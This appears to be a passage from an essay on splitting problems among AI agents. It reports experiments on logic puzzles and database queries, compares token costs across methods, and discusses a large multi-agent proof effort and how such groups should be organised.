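The main experiment used stories that conceal a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables. An agent filled in the variables over several rounds and learned whether its answers broke any condition. In the ordinary version, the agent saw all the conditions each time, while in the decomposed version it saw only the conditions in the same sub-problem as a broken one. Decomposition raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B.

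A smaller test also compared costs:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 22.0% | 24,179 |
| Dividing the puzzle without using its constraint structure | 22.0% | 129,201 |
| Exploring several lines of reasoning and keeping the best | 26.8% | 209,976 |
| Tree decomposition | 29.3% | 19,247 |

The percentages correspond to 9, 9, 11 and 12 of the 41 puzzles, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in token use are large. Generic division used five times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning and solved no more puzzles, as one would expect when the pieces depend on each other.

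Dividing the task also helped with writing database queries. A question about singers and concerts, for example, may need a third table that records who sang where. The agent first worked with the singers and the linking table, then received its result along with the next group of tables. Accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for the method that explores several lines of reasoning.

These results support mapping a problem's dependencies before dividing it, but the experiments did not test a tree of isolated workers. One agent handled the sub-problems in turn, and in the logic puzzles it could still see the full puzzle text. The benefit may have come from directing its attention to the relevant conditions. A program divided the problems using an exact description of the constraints, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a standard solver could have solved the puzzles directly.

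### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Developers now run groups far larger than any in these experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, then an open Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about a century.

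A computer checked the finished proof. Such checks make a correct result highly demonstrable, because nobody has to trust the agent that produced it. They could also reduce the damage from errors passed up a tree or copied between neighbours, if agents can check intermediate results too. But we cannot tell from the number of agents and the running time who divided the problem or who could read whose work. The result is therefore evidence that a very large group can succeed at a hard problem, but it does not show whether a tree or a more connected network is the better way to organise one.
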